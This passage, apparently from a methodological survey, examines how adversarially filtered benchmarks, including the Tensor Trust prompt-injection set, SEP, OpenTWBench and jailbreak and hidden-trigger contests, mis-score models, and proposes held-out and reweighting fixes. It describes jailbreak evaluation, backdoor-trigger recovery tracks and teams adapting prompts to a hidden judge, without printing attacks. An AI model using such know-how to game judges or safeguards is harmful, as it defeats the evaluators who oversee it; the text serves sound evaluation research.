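Prompt-injection benchmarks can have faulty items too. In Tensor Trust, the defense is supposed to give the model a way to recognise the access code. Penman searched the defense text of 776 hijacking rows for the code and found that 148 of them, or 19%, don't contain it. Penman also gave each correct code to Qwen3.5-9B and recorded whether it granted access:

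| | Access granted | Access refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| Code appears in the defense | 512 | 116 |
| Code doesn't appear | 71 | 77 |

A defense can work without stating its code. Toyer and colleagues' examples of leaked defenses include a "riddle" type, which only hints at the code. One tells the user to name the loser of the 2018 World Cup final, and the code is "Croatia". Searching the defense for that word finds nothing, but a model with some knowledge of football can apply the rule.

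Other defenses omit information the model needs. One tells it to grant access if the password matches the correct one, but never states the correct one. Penman suggests that Qwen often grants access here because it guesses that a plausible word is the password. But elsewhere the paper attributes all 71 grants in the table to rules that a model can apply without seeing the code. Both probably happen, and one would have to read the rows to know how often each does.

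The original filter may have made this worse. A defense that gives no clue to its code can pass the two-of-three validity check only if the models guess that the code they are given is correct, so the filter favours defenses on which they do. A more careful model would refuse access, and its defense validity would fall even though refusing is sensible.

Penman also reports that, in a subset of 165 rows, 32% lack the code. The software of another project, ASIDE, had no place for text after the attack, so it dropped every row with a closing defense. About 12% of all rows state the code only in the closing defense.

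Some faults don't show up in a text search. One defense requires a visitor to enter Einstein's mass-energy formula and then name the best-known Inca ruler, but the code on file leaves out the ruler, so a model that follows the rule must reject the "correct" code. Another defense has a broken length test, and by Penman's account a model that follows it correctly lets everyone in. Almost any attack would succeed against that defense, so the adversarial filter would be very likely to keep it. Toyer and colleagues removed bad pairs by hand after filtering, but evidently missed a few. Penman gives examples of these faults but doesn't count them, so we can't tell how much they lower the models' robustness scores.

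Scoring can also create false successes. The extraction benchmark counts an attack as successful if the code appears anywhere in the reply, and a short code can turn up inside an ordinary word. When Penman required the code to stand as a separate word, the extraction rate on Qwen fell from 42.1% to 37.7%. Since the original filter also looked for the code anywhere in the reply, it would have favoured pairs with short codes.

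To measure validity, Penman kept only the 583 rows on which Qwen accepted the correct code. This removes most of the impossible rows, but it also removes sound rows that Qwen got wrong. Because the filter selects rows on which Qwen succeeds, Qwen's validity starts near 100%. The filtered rows are fine for comparing Qwen with and without a protective method, but they would put any other model at a disadvantage.

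### Finding the faults before release

Penman found these problems by running items with no attack in them and checking whether the scoring still reported one. On another benchmark, SEP, the scoring counted 18 cases of the protected model obeying a planted instruction. It also counted three of these when there was no planted instruction. In one, the expected answer was "pen", which the scoring found inside "open mic night". This check requires one extra reply per item.

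Builders of question benchmarks can use the filter to find errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, flagged every multiple-choice question that at most one model answered correctly, then compared each with the original exam. Two had wrong answer keys, both from a high-school exam with 25 such questions. The others were hard, depended on an image, or referred to another question that the models hadn't been given.

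This is nearly the rule that builders use to choose hard items, and it picks out the items that most need checking. In the example with 1,000 questions, reviewers would find all 50 wrong answer keys by checking the 145 questions that the filter kept. But they would have to work out each answer themselves, which takes longer than the few minutes that reviewers spent on many questions in Humanity's Last Exam.

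## How should models be held out to measure transfer fairly?

Checking can remove faulty items, but it can't show how much harder the remaining ones are for the models that selected them. To measure that, builders need results from models that had no part in the selection. They can arrange this in several ways:

| Design | What it protects against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a split between reference and held-out models | Selecting items by the held-out models' own mistakes | Scores of the two groups aren't comparable |
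| Hold out whole families | The same, plus mistakes shared with relatives | Fewer models left to do the selecting |
| Hold out models released later | Builders picking held-out models that suit the benchmark | A wait, and newer models are usually stronger as well |
| Leave out one model at a time | A result that depends on one lucky split | Every model has to run on all the candidates |
| Score each model only on items selected without it | The penalty for helping to select | Models take different tests |
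| Hide the target model in a contest | Attackers tuning their attacks to the target | Participants have to trust the organisers |

### Choosing a split

*EvalBuilder* (2026), a clear example of the fixed split, tests whether language models can build small benchmarks that rank models in the same order as a larger one. The builder may query only the "visible" models. The researchers then collect new responses from both visible and held-out models, so that chance results in the run used for selection don't carry over. For each pair of models, they check whether the small and large benchmarks rank the same model higher.

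One measure combines pairs of two held-out models with pairs of one held-out and one visible model. It would be better to report these separately. A penalty on the visible models can reverse the order of a mixed pair, but not the order of two held-out models, because it applies to neither of them.

The choice of held-out models also matters. *Benchmark^2* (2026) selects parts of existing benchmarks and checks the result on three held-out Qwen2.5 base models. Their ranks stayed the same in mathematics and moved by an average of 1.3 places on knowledge questions. But results from three models in one family are weak evidence about other families, and the smallest model was apparently so weak that it would have stayed in 14th place under almost any selection.

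For their Japanese medical benchmark, Liu and colleagues instead compared 15 models from the five families used in the filter with three models from developers that had no part in it (Grok-4, GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2). They reasoned that if the filter favoured its own families, all five should score above the three outsiders. That test is too demanding, because the filter could add three points to all five families' safety scores and still leave a weak family below a strong outsider. Comparing each model's score before and after filtering would remove most of the effect of these differences in ability.

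### OpenTWBench leaves out one model at a time

*OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of score, along with a leave-one-out test. One part of the benchmark has four-option questions about everyday life in Taiwan. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b drafted the questions from a community-written reference site, and another model checked each answer against the source text, which left 2,665 questions. The team ran these on seven open-weight models from five developers and published the 1,696 that at least one model got wrong. The seven models scored between 46.9% and 74.6% on the published questions, which the team considered a useful level of difficulty.

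To find out whether this difficulty carries over to other models, the team removed one model at a time, selected questions with the other six, and tested the removed model on the result:

| Held-out model | Score on all 2,665 | Held-out score | Average of the six selecting models | Gap | Questions selected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral Large 675B | 83.9% | 75.4% | 54.7% | +20.7 | 1,679 |
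| Gemma 4 31B | 73.9% | 61.3% | 56.2% | +5.1 | 1,633 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 70.1% | 56.3% | 56.3% | 0.0 | 1,599 |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 70.9% | 56.1% | 57.2% | −1.2 | 1,643 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 69.3% | 54.2% | 57.1% | −2.9 | 1,622 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.2% | 52.9% | 54.7% | −1.8 | 1,505 |

The table has only six rows because the paper gives no results for the seventh model, Llama 3.1 405B. We can work out from the pool's published averages that it scored about 78% on all the questions and 66% on the selected ones.

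Huang and colleagues draw two conclusions that are not well supported. The first is that selection has almost no bias for mid-ranked models, because their gaps are within three points of zero. The second is that the held-out ranking matches the ranking on all 2,665 questions at every position.

The gap compares a model with six others, so it mixes the effect of selection with differences in ability. A better test compares each model with itself, in the pool and held out. The paper doesn't make this comparison, but its figures are enough to calculate it. The rule keeps every question that any pool model missed, so a model's in-pool score is

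in-pool score = 1 − (its errors on all 2,665 questions ÷ 1,696)

Llama 3.3 missed 33.8% of the 2,665 questions, or 901. Dividing by 1,696 gives an error rate of 53.1% and a score of 46.9%, exactly the published figure. For the other five models, the formula also comes within 0.1 points of the published score. The number of questions selected without a model gives one more useful figure. Leaving out Llama 3.3 reduced the set from 1,696 to 1,505, so there were 191 questions that only Llama 3.3 had missed. These are our own calculations for all six models:

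| Model | In the pool | Held out | Difference | Questions only this model missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral Large 675B | 74.7% | 75.4% | +0.7 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 59.0% | 61.3% | +2.3 | 63 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.0% | 56.3% | +3.3 | 97 |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 54.3% | 56.1% | +1.8 | 53 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 51.8% | 54.2% | +2.4 | 74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.9% | 52.9% | +6.0 | 191 |

Every model scores higher when held out, by 2.8 points on average. Scores rise because, under the filtering rule, leaving a model out removes only questions that it got wrong. The size of the increase depends on how many mistakes the model makes that no other pool model makes.

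The paper found a gap of only −1.8 points for Llama 3.3 because holding out this weak model removed most of its deficit. On all 2,665 questions, Llama 3.3 had about 218 fewer correct answers than the average of the other six models. The selection without it dropped the 191 questions that only it had missed, which left it 27 answers behind on the remaining 1,505 questions, or 1.8%. The other models with gaps near zero benefited in the same way, by 53 to 97 answers.

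The paper's table contains an exception to its ranking claim. Nemotron beats Gemma 3 by 70.9% to 70.1% on all the questions, but loses by 56.1% to 56.3% when each is held out. That difference is well within the noise, so it matters less than the bias. The pool models' ranking on the published set matches their ranking on all the questions, but this isn't evidence of fairness, because the "any" rule always preserves their order on the selecting run.

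### What the bias does to the leaderboard

The team also tested Qwen3.8-27B, which had no part in writing or selecting the questions. It scored 72.0% on all 2,665 questions and 59.0% on the published set, while Gemma 4 scored 73.9% and 59.0%. Gemma 4 therefore lost its whole 1.9-point lead, although Huang and colleagues present the tie as a sign that the ranking of neighbouring models survived. The filter discarded about 51 questions that Qwen got wrong, because all seven pool models had answered them correctly. It discarded none that Gemma 4 got wrong. Gemma 4's held-out score of 61.3% puts it 2.3 points ahead again, though on slightly different questions.

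In the paper, gemma-3-4B-T1-it, a small model tuned for Taiwan, scores 46.2%, within a point of Llama 3.3's 46.9%, although Llama 3.3 has about 17 times as many parameters. But the pool used to select the questions included Llama 3.3 and not the small model. When Llama 3.3 is left out of the pool, 191 questions are removed, and Llama 3.3 scores 52.9% on the remaining 1,505. If the small model did as well on the removed questions as on the others, it would stay at about 46%, nearly seven points behind. Even if it had missed all 191, it would reach only 52.1%.

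The intended difficulty range of 46.9% to 74.6% didn't last long. The team fixed the selection on 24 August 2026, and by 14 October only 29 of the 108 models on the public leaderboard scored within that range. Another 22 scored above it, and the best reached 91.6%. Huang and colleagues say the range lasted about six weeks, though their two dates are just over seven weeks apart. They point out that the questions still separate models well, since the scores are spread over 91 points.

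It's less clear that six weeks of progress caused this. The pool contained only open-weight models, while Google's closed Gemini models hold the top three places. Some closed models might already have scored above the range in August. A builder who wants to measure how fast a benchmark ages should therefore test the strongest available models on the day they fix the selection, even if those models aren't used to make it.

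### When every model takes a different test

Leave-one-out scores come from different sets of test items, so ranking models by them is risky. One solution is to check the ranking on the items that all the sets share. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which benchmarks models that misbehave after narrow fine-tuning, removed the items that overlapped with the subject of each model's fine-tuning. It then ranked the models on the shared items, and this ranking had a correlation of 0.905 with the original. But for three kinds of behaviour, only 16, 23 and 1 of the 400 items were shared, so the check could not include those behaviours.

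If the sets come from leave-one-out filtering, shared questions also bring back the bias that the filtering was meant to remove. In OpenTWBench, a question is in all the sets only if at least two models missed it, so all the pool models help decide which questions are shared.

A cleaner method is to compare two models at a time, on items selected without either of them. Both then take the same test, and neither influenced it. OpenTWBench's figures let us calculate the result for one pair. On all 2,665 questions, Nemotron has about 21 more correct answers than Gemma 3. On questions selected by the other five models, Gemma 3 has about 23 more. The order reverses because this selection drops the 97 questions that only Gemma 3 missed and the 53 that only Nemotron missed. (Leads this small could be chance in either direction.)

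This comparison treats the two models equally, but it uses questions that are hard for other models, so it may rank the two differently than the original pool would. To estimate the ranking on the original pool, a builder also needs to test every model on the same random sample of the unfiltered candidates.

### Contests with a hidden target

Contest organisers can stop attackers from tuning their attacks to a model by keeping its identity secret. The Competition for LLM and Agent Safety, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, used this design. NeurIPS's *CLAS 2024* (2024) lists three tracks, one for jailbreaks and two for recovering hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. In the jailbreak track, the organisers ran each submitted prompt on two models. The organiser Xiang (2024) explained in *ABout track I evaluation* that they told the teams one was Gemma-2B-it but kept the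 other secret. A third model, also secret, judged the replies.

In *Evaluation Pipeline for Jailbreaking Track in Testing Phase*, a participant, Anand K. (2024), asked for scores on individual prompts. The organisers refused because they wanted methods that generalise. The leaderboard gave only the total scores for each of the two models and their average.

In a thread titled *Question about Track 1*, the participant xxxcs (2024) objected that hiding the target model was unfair because the ranking would depend on luck or on who could guess the model. The organisers replied that they had hidden the target to reward attacks that transfer, and had announced this from the start. Only a few of them knew which models were hidden, and they promised to name both after the contest.

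The objection has some merit. A team can do well on one hidden model because its attacks generalise or because they happen to suit that model, and a single score doesn't distinguish the two. Using several hidden models from different developers would have made luck less important and guessing less useful.

Feedback can also weaken the secrecy of a hidden evaluator. On the last scheduled day of testing, Xiang (2024), in *About Track I Evaluation*, announced that half of the jailbreak score, which had come entirely from the hidden judge, would now come from a check for words typical of refusals. A participant replied that their team had already changed its method after seeing its scores, because they thought the judge was biased. The organisers rescored all the entries and gave every team two more submissions. With a public evaluator, teams might have found problems with the scoring earlier,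 but they could also have written prompts to fool the judge.

*Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of a contest at the computer vision conference CVPR. Teams tried to make driving models give wrong answers by altering camera images, and could also add text to the questions. In the first phase, they attacked a known model, DriveLM-Agent. In the second, their score was the average for DriveLM-Agent and a hidden model, Dolphins.

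The ranking changed a lot. The team that won the first phase came sixth on the second leaderboard, and the team in 18th place rose to second. Across the 17 teams in the top 20 both times, we calculate a rank correlation of only 0.51. The report rightly warns that the scores can't isolate the effect of the hidden model. The second phase also had new scenes, and teams had time to change their methods. The best score rose from 56.8 to 76.6, which could mean better attacks or an easier hidden target. Running the saved first-phase entries unchanged on Dolphins, or publishing separate scores for the two models, would measure transfer directly.

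### How independent are held-out models?

A held-out model can still make almost the same mistakes as a reference model. High attack success on it is then weak evidence that the attacks transfer to models that are really different.

Holding out models by developer, as builders usually do, removes less of the overlap between models than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used regression to estimate what makes two models more likely to give the same wrong answer. On a leaderboard of 71 models, coming from the same company added only 2.2 percentage points to two models' rate of agreement, while both being one standard deviation more accurate than average added 13.5 points.

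The pattern was different on a leaderboard of 349 models, where sharing a company added 6.6 points and sharing an architecture added 7.6, while higher accuracy in both models added 5.0. Holding out a family therefore helps, but it may help least with strong models. Grouping models by name can also miss similar ones. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

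OpenTWBench gives a rough idea of how often models fail on the same item, whether or not they give the same wrong answer. Of its 2,665 questions, there were 1,696 that at least one of its seven models got wrong. If the models had made their mistakes independently, there would have been about 2,370. Models from five developers often failed on the same questions, presumably because some facts about Taiwan are more obscure than others.

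### Unusual and stronger models

Research on shrinking benchmarks gives more evidence about selecting items with one group of models and testing another group on them. Its goal is to find a small set of items that predicts a model's score on the full benchmark, rather than to make the test harder.

*Anchor Points* (Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2023) uses the results of at least ten source models to choose a small set of test items. It measures, for each pair of items, whether models that are confident in the right answer to one tend to be confident in the right answer to the other. It then groups items that behave alike and keeps one from each group, weighted by the group's size. Using 1 to 30 of these items ranked 87 model-prompt combinations better than using random samples. In one example, 30 items predicted the answers of Falcon-7B, a held-out model, to 842 other items with 92% agreement.

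The method works only if items are related in the same way for the target model as for the source models. Vivek and colleagues say this isn't always true and that some target models get poor predictions as a result. For example, relationships learned from the BERT family carried over badly to other families. Using source models from all the families worked best.

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 such methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models. Every method could see a target model's answers to 50 items and had to estimate its score on the whole benchmark. In one experiment, they split the models into source and target groups at random. In the other, the weakest half were the sources and the strongest 30% were the targets. The average errors, in percentage points, included:

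| Method | Random split | Stronger targets |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average score on 50 random items | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Anchor Points, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Anchor Points, regression | 3.6 | 13.4 |
| Best method on the random split | 2.7 | 12.8 |

The best method on the random split searched 10,000 random sets of items and fitted a regression to each. On stronger models, its error was nearly three times that of a plain average over random items. Even with 200 items, its error on stronger models was 11.1 points, compared with 2.0 for the plain average. Only one of the other ten methods beat the plain average on stronger models, by about 13% with 50 items.

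Much of this failure comes from the prediction step, since the weighted Anchor Points average, which fits no regression, got only slightly worse. But errors also grew for targets whose pattern of right and wrong answers differed from the source models'. Checking transfer on a random selection of existing models is therefore an easier test, and its results may not apply to next year's models.

Including strong models among the references should help. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), removing the stronger reference models made predictions much less accurate than removing the weaker ones did. But strong models are also the best ones to hold out, because they most resemble future releases. One way around this is to rotate which models serve as references and which are held out.

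Another option is to refuse to predict scores for unusual models. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) groups models by their scores on other benchmarks and predicts a new model's results only from its own group. If the group has fewer than three models, it gives no estimate.

### A protocol for twelve models

Suppose a builder has 4,000 candidate attack-defense pairs, already checked by people, and twelve models from five developers. Developer A has four models, B has three, C and D have two each, and E has one. A reasonable protocol would be:

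1. Write down the filter rule and choose one reference model from each developer before running anything, for example the strongest it had released by a set date. The other seven models never select items.
2. Set aside 400 candidates at random as an unfiltered control sample.
3. Run the other 3,600 once on each of the five reference models, for 18,000 replies. If two developers' models fail on nearly the same pairs, treat them as one family and leave them out together.
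4. Build five versions of the benchmark, each without one developer. The version without A keeps the pairs that beat at least two of the reference models from B, C, D and E. If A's models wrote any of the attacks, remove those from this version too.
5. Run all twelve models three times on every selected pair and on the control sample. Don't reuse the results from step 3 as scores.

Suppose 250 pairs beat exactly two of the five reference models and another 250 beat three or more. The pairs that beat three or more are in all five versions, and those that beat exactly two are in three versions each. The versions average 400 pairs and contain 500 different pairs in total. Step 5 needs 32,400 replies (900 pairs × 3 runs × 12 models).

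Each model's main score comes from the version of the benchmark built without its developer's models. The control sample measures how often attacks from the original pool succeed. To compare a model from developer A directly with one from developer B, the builder uses the pairs that beat at least two of the reference models from C, D and E, which requires no new runs. If successes are spread evenly over the reference models, this leaves about 250 to 325 pairs. That gives a standard error of around three points on a score near 50%, so differences of a few points will remain uncertain.

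The same results give an estimate of the family penalty. Suppose attacks succeed against A's three other models 44% of the time on the version without B, which A helped to select, and 38% of the time on the version without A. Part of this six-point difference may arise because one version is harder. The builder can estimate that part using models from C, D and E, because those developers helped to select both versions. If the rates for those models are 42% and 41%, difficulty accounts for about one point, and the penalty for A's family is about five. The builder can repeat this with C, D and E in place of B and average the results. The penalty for E's family can't be estimated, because E's only model is a reference model.

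A new model from one of the five reference developers is tested on the version of the benchmark built without that developer's models. A model from any other developer is tested on all five versions, and its scores are averaged. The builder should publish the selection date next to every score and add the newest models to the reference set only in a new edition.

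## Can the bias be corrected after the benchmark is built?

Only builders who still have results on all the candidates can use leave-one-out selection. Anyone else has to work from scores on the items that passed the filter. Those scores are sometimes enough to estimate what a model would have scored on the original pool, depending on how the filter chose items and what the builders recorded about the ones it removed.

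### Restoring the original mix of difficulty

Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, start from the fact that an overall score is a weighted sum. If we sort the items into difficulty levels, then

overall score = sum over all levels of (share of items at that level × score at that level)

A filter that favours hard items changes the share of items at each difficulty level. If it doesn't change the model's score within each level, weighting those scores by the original shares gives the original overall score.

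Suppose a pool of 1,000 attacks has three levels of strength, and a filter keeps 200 of them:

| Attack strength | In the pool | In the benchmark | Success rate against model M |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Weak | 600 | 20 | 5% |
| Medium | 300 | 100 | 30% |
| Strong | 100 | 80 | 80% |

On the benchmark, 95 of the 200 attacks (47.5%) succeed. Weighting each group of attacks by its share of the pool gives a success rate of 0.6 × 5% + 0.3 × 30% + 0.1 × 80% = 20%.

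The corrected figure depends heavily on a few weak attacks. Only one of the 20 succeeded, and if a second had, the estimate would have been 23%. The corrected figure's standard error is about 3.3 points, compared with 2.8 for 200 attacks drawn at random from the pool.

The correction works only if the kept items at each level are a fair sample of the original items at that level. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues call a change to a benchmark "recoverable" when this holds.

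They tested the method on three older collections of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and everyday objects (CIFAR10). They grouped the images into five levels of difficulty, using earlier measurements of many classifiers' average error on each image. Then they made three harder versions of each collection. The first mixed random images with the hardest ones from a reserve. The second did the same but took equal numbers of hard images from each class. The third left out the easiest images as well. They trained two kinds of neural network on every version and compared the corrected scores with the networks' real scores on the original mix.

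For the first and third versions, all 12 corrected scores were within 0.8 percentage points of the real ones, while the uncorrected scores were up to 17.7 points too low. Balancing the classes made the correction less accurate, with errors of up to 3.8 points, because it changed which images represented each level.

These results mostly confirm the arithmetic. The team chose hard images by the same difficulty measure it later used for the correction, rather than by any single classifier's mistakes, so the fair-sample condition nearly held by design. The third version had no images at the easiest level, and the main text doesn't explain what accuracy the team assumed for that level.

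### Why attacks break the condition

Attacks of equal average difficulty can work for different reasons. Suppose 200 attacks each beat exactly one of four models, 50 per model. Each attack has an average success rate of 25%, so they all belong to the same difficulty level. If the builders filter against model R, only the 50 attacks that beat R remain. Within this level, the attack success rate rises from 25% to 100% on R and falls to zero on the other three models. Reweighting by level can't fix this, since the remaining attacks all have the same weight.

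Measuring difficulty on the reference model R can be even less helpful. If the builders reuse the run that selected the attacks, difficulty has only two levels, attacks that beat R and attacks that didn't, and the benchmark includes only the first. We know how many attacks failed against R, but not how other models would have scored on them.

Mehrbakhsh and colleagues recommend measuring difficulty either with systems built before the benchmark became adversarial or by a property of the item itself, such as how blurred an image is. Attacks have no obvious equivalent of blur. A benchmark builder could record an attack's length, language or type of trick, but none of these determines how well the attack works.

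In *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, Pan and Pan (2026) measured how much bias can remain after a correction for difficulty. They gave 1,000 arithmetic problems to GLM-5.3, then changed an intermediate value in each and checked whether the model's answer changed correctly. It did so on 50.7% of all the problems, but on 58.1% of those the model had originally solved. Some published evaluations report only the rate for originally solved problems. The gap between the two rates follows the same covariance formula as a filter's bias, although here the selection keeps successes instead of failures.

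Pan and Pan measured difficulty by the number of steps open to such a change. Differences between problems with more and fewer of these steps accounted for 42.8% of the gap, but weighting by this measure removed only 23% to 34% of it, leaving about five or six points of bias. A better measure might have removed more, but Pan and Pan could check the result only because they had scored every problem, including those the selection would have dropped.

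*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) simulated a similar problem in medicine, where a factor hidden from the prediction model partly determined which patients got a test. Weights based on the visible features made no difference to the predictions, but weights that included the hidden factor improved them substantially. In a filtered set of attacks, the reference model's quirks correspond to the hidden factor.

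### Weighting by the chance of survival

A more general correction uses each item's chance of surviving the filter. If an attack had one chance in four, then for every such attack in the benchmark there were on average four in the pool, so we count it four times. Survey statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, and Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, use it as a baseline for AI evaluation:

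estimated success rate = sum over kept items of (result ÷ chance of survival) ÷ number of items in the pool

An item's result is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. Each item has some probability q of surviving the filtering. If it survives, it adds its result divided by q to the total, and otherwise it adds nothing. Its average contribution therefore equals its result, which removes the selection bias.

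In the earlier example with 1,000 attack-defense pairs, the chance of survival was 0.8 for the 200 pairs that R was weak against and 0.05 for the other 800. Model M fails on 70 of the 200 surviving pairs, 68 from the first group and 2 from the second. Dividing each group's failures by its chance of survival gives 68 ÷ 0.8 + 2 ÷ 0.05 = 125, or 12.5% of the 1,000 pairs. This is M's true rate on the pool, whereas its unweighted rate is 35%. The correction handles attacks that work mainly on R because the weights depend on R's own results rather than on average difficulty.

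This correction is fragile, though. Two successes supply almost a third of M's total, and one more or one fewer such success would move the estimate by two points. The builders also have to know each pair's chance of surviving the filter. They could estimate it by running each surviving pair on R again, but a pair with a 5% chance of beating R will fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time. Its estimated chance would then be zero, and the formula would divide by zero. A stricter filter makes the correction even more fragile. If a pair had to beat R on three of five runs, each weak pair would have about one chance in 860 of surviving, so a single survivor might have to represent all 800 weak pairs.

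### A random sample of the discarded items

Reweighting the surviving questions cannot correct for questions that had no chance of surviving. For example, OpenTWBench's filter dropped 969 questions, including about 51 that the held-out model Qwen3.8-27B got wrong. The published questions contain no information about these errors. If we assumed that Qwen got all 969 right, we would estimate its score on the full pool at 73.9%, level with Gemma 4, but its real score is 72.0%.

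Suppose the builders had also published 97 of the discarded questions, drawn at random. About five of Qwen's 51 errors would be among them. Counting each of the 97 questions ten times would bring the estimate back to about 72%, with a standard error of 0.8 points. Every question would have a known chance of inclusion, 100% if it passed the filter and 10% if it didn't. The builders wouldn't need a theory of how the filter works, and they could still publish the hard questions as a separate test.

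"Active testing" varies the chance of selection from item to item. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) defines the aim as making the estimate as precise as possible on a limited budget while keeping it unbiased for the full pool. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) uses a low-compute substitute model to help choose the items. A benchmark builder could use the reference models' results for this instead, as long as every item had a nonzero chance of selection.

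Kawano and colleagues show that ignoring unequal chances of selection can bias an evaluation. They used PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people rated every response from a language model, and sampled rejected responses about twice as often as the others. Collecting more ratings didn't remove the bias in the average rating, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true average much less than 95% of the time. They also point out that nobody can check an assumed model of the selection using the selected data alone.

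Builders can make the estimate from a small random sample more precise by adding predictions. The reference models' results on every candidate, including the discarded ones, can help predict how a new model would do on each. The estimate is the average prediction over the pool, corrected by the predictions' average error in the random sample. If the predictions average 15% over the pool and are three points too low on average in the sample, the estimate is 18%.

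Zhang and colleagues compared methods for shrinking benchmarks and found that only one method, which was of this kind, beat a plain random average on stronger models, though its gain depended on how similar the models were. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) similarly found that, on stronger models, a random sample did better than every method except a related one, whose results were too close to the random sample's to tell apart.

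### Reporting the two parts separately

A simpler remedy is to publish separate scores for filtered items and items that never went through the filter. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), an early test of whether language models repeat popular misconceptions, can be scored this way. Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly, tried them on the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters), and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used this experience to write another 380 questions without testing them on the model.

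The paper gives each model's average truthfulness on all 817 questions and on the 380 unfiltered ones, from which we can calculate the score on the filtered part:

| Model | Filtered questions | Unfiltered questions | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3 175B (filter model) | 14.4% | 28.4% | +14.0 |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 21.7% | 25.8% | +4.1 |
| GPT-3 1.3B | 30.3% | 31.6% | +1.3 |
| GPT-3 350M | 28.8% | 37.8% | +9.0 |
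| GPT-J 6B | 23.8% | 28.7% | +4.9 |

GPT-3 175B, the model used for filtering, scored 14 points higher on the unfiltered questions than on the filtered ones. The 13 other models, including several not in the table, scored 2.5 points higher on average. This suggests that filtering lowered GPT-3 175B's score on the filtered questions by about 11 or 12 points, beyond any general difference in difficulty.

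The filtering also affects the paper's best-known finding, that larger models were generally less truthful. GPT-3 175B is seven points behind the 6.7B version on the filtered questions but slightly ahead on the unfiltered ones, though that lead is small enough to be chance. The filter may therefore be why the 175B model ranks last among the GPT-3 models. The broader pattern is better supported, because the smallest GPT-3 still beats the largest by nine points on the unfiltered questions. GPT-J also scores well below its smaller relatives, and no model from that family was used to filter the questions.

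The penalty depended on the prompt as well as the model. Lin and colleagues filtered with one standard prompt. Under five other prompt settings, the same GPT-3 model scored only 2 to 7 points higher on the unfiltered part than on the filtered part. Benchmark builders who report which model they filtered with should therefore report its prompt too.

The unfiltered questions aren't a random sample of the original candidates, because their writers had already learned what fooled GPT-3. These questions show that the filter worked against one model in particular, but they can't be used to recover the scores on the original pool.

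*Benchmark Inflation* (2024) describes building a new set of questions to match TruthfulQA, to check whether models had gained an unfair advantage from the public version. The team matched only the unfiltered part, partly because the GPT-3 model that did the filtering was no longer available. Builders who save the reference models' replies to every candidate question at least keep a record of what the filter did.

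### Linking different tests with item response theory

If two benchmarks used different filters, their scores aren't directly comparable even when both are accurate. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, tries to put them on a common scale. In the simplest version, which *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) applies to models that mark exam answers, the chance of success depends only on ability minus difficulty:

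chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Another common version adds a slope for each item, since some items separate strong from weak models better than others.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to link 38 benchmarks through 1,324 scores from 179 models. It fits one capability number per model, and a difficulty and a slope per benchmark. The collection includes HellaSwag, WinoGrande and Adversarial NLI, which all used adversarial filtering but with different reference models. WinoGrande's difficulty is the zero point of the scale.

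If two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, a model with a capability of 2 should score 73% on the one with difficulty 1 and 27% on the one with difficulty 3. If the only effect of filtering is to make a benchmark harder for every model, the estimated difficulty rises and the capability estimate stays the same.

That requires a single capability number to be enough to describe each model, a smooth S-shaped relation between capability and score, and enough models with results on several benchmarks to connect them. Ho and colleagues dropped any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. A penalty on one model family breaks the first assumption. Suppose a reference model also has a capability of 2 but scores 10% on the harder benchmark because it was used to select the items. From that score alone, its capability would be estimated at 0.8. If it has many other results, the estimate will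 stay near 2, with an unexplained shortfall of 17 percentage points on the harder benchmark.

Such a shortfall could reveal the penalty, but a model that is bad at that type of task would show the same shortfall. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, which they attribute to specialisation. They also warn that the difficulty of the newest benchmarks is probably overestimated, because most models still score near the bottom. Filtering also pushes scores down.

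They used average scores because item-level results weren't available for many benchmarks. With item-level data, a builder could check whether particular items are unusually hard for one model family. *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions* (2026) represents each model with several abilities instead of one, which allows for some specialisation. Builders can also estimate difficulty without using models' results. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) describes ADeLe, which uses written rubrics to rate the demands of each item.

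Attack benchmarks often lack the overlap that linking needs. Maple and colleagues report that attacks raised the rate of unsafe replies by 7.57 points in version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark, compared with 19.8 points in version 0.5. They warn that the smaller increase doesn't show models became safer, since the two versions differ in their models, harmful requests, attacks and judges. Testing the same few models on both sets of attacks, with the same judge, would be a start toward linking them.

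## Can a fixed set of selected attacks show that a defense works?

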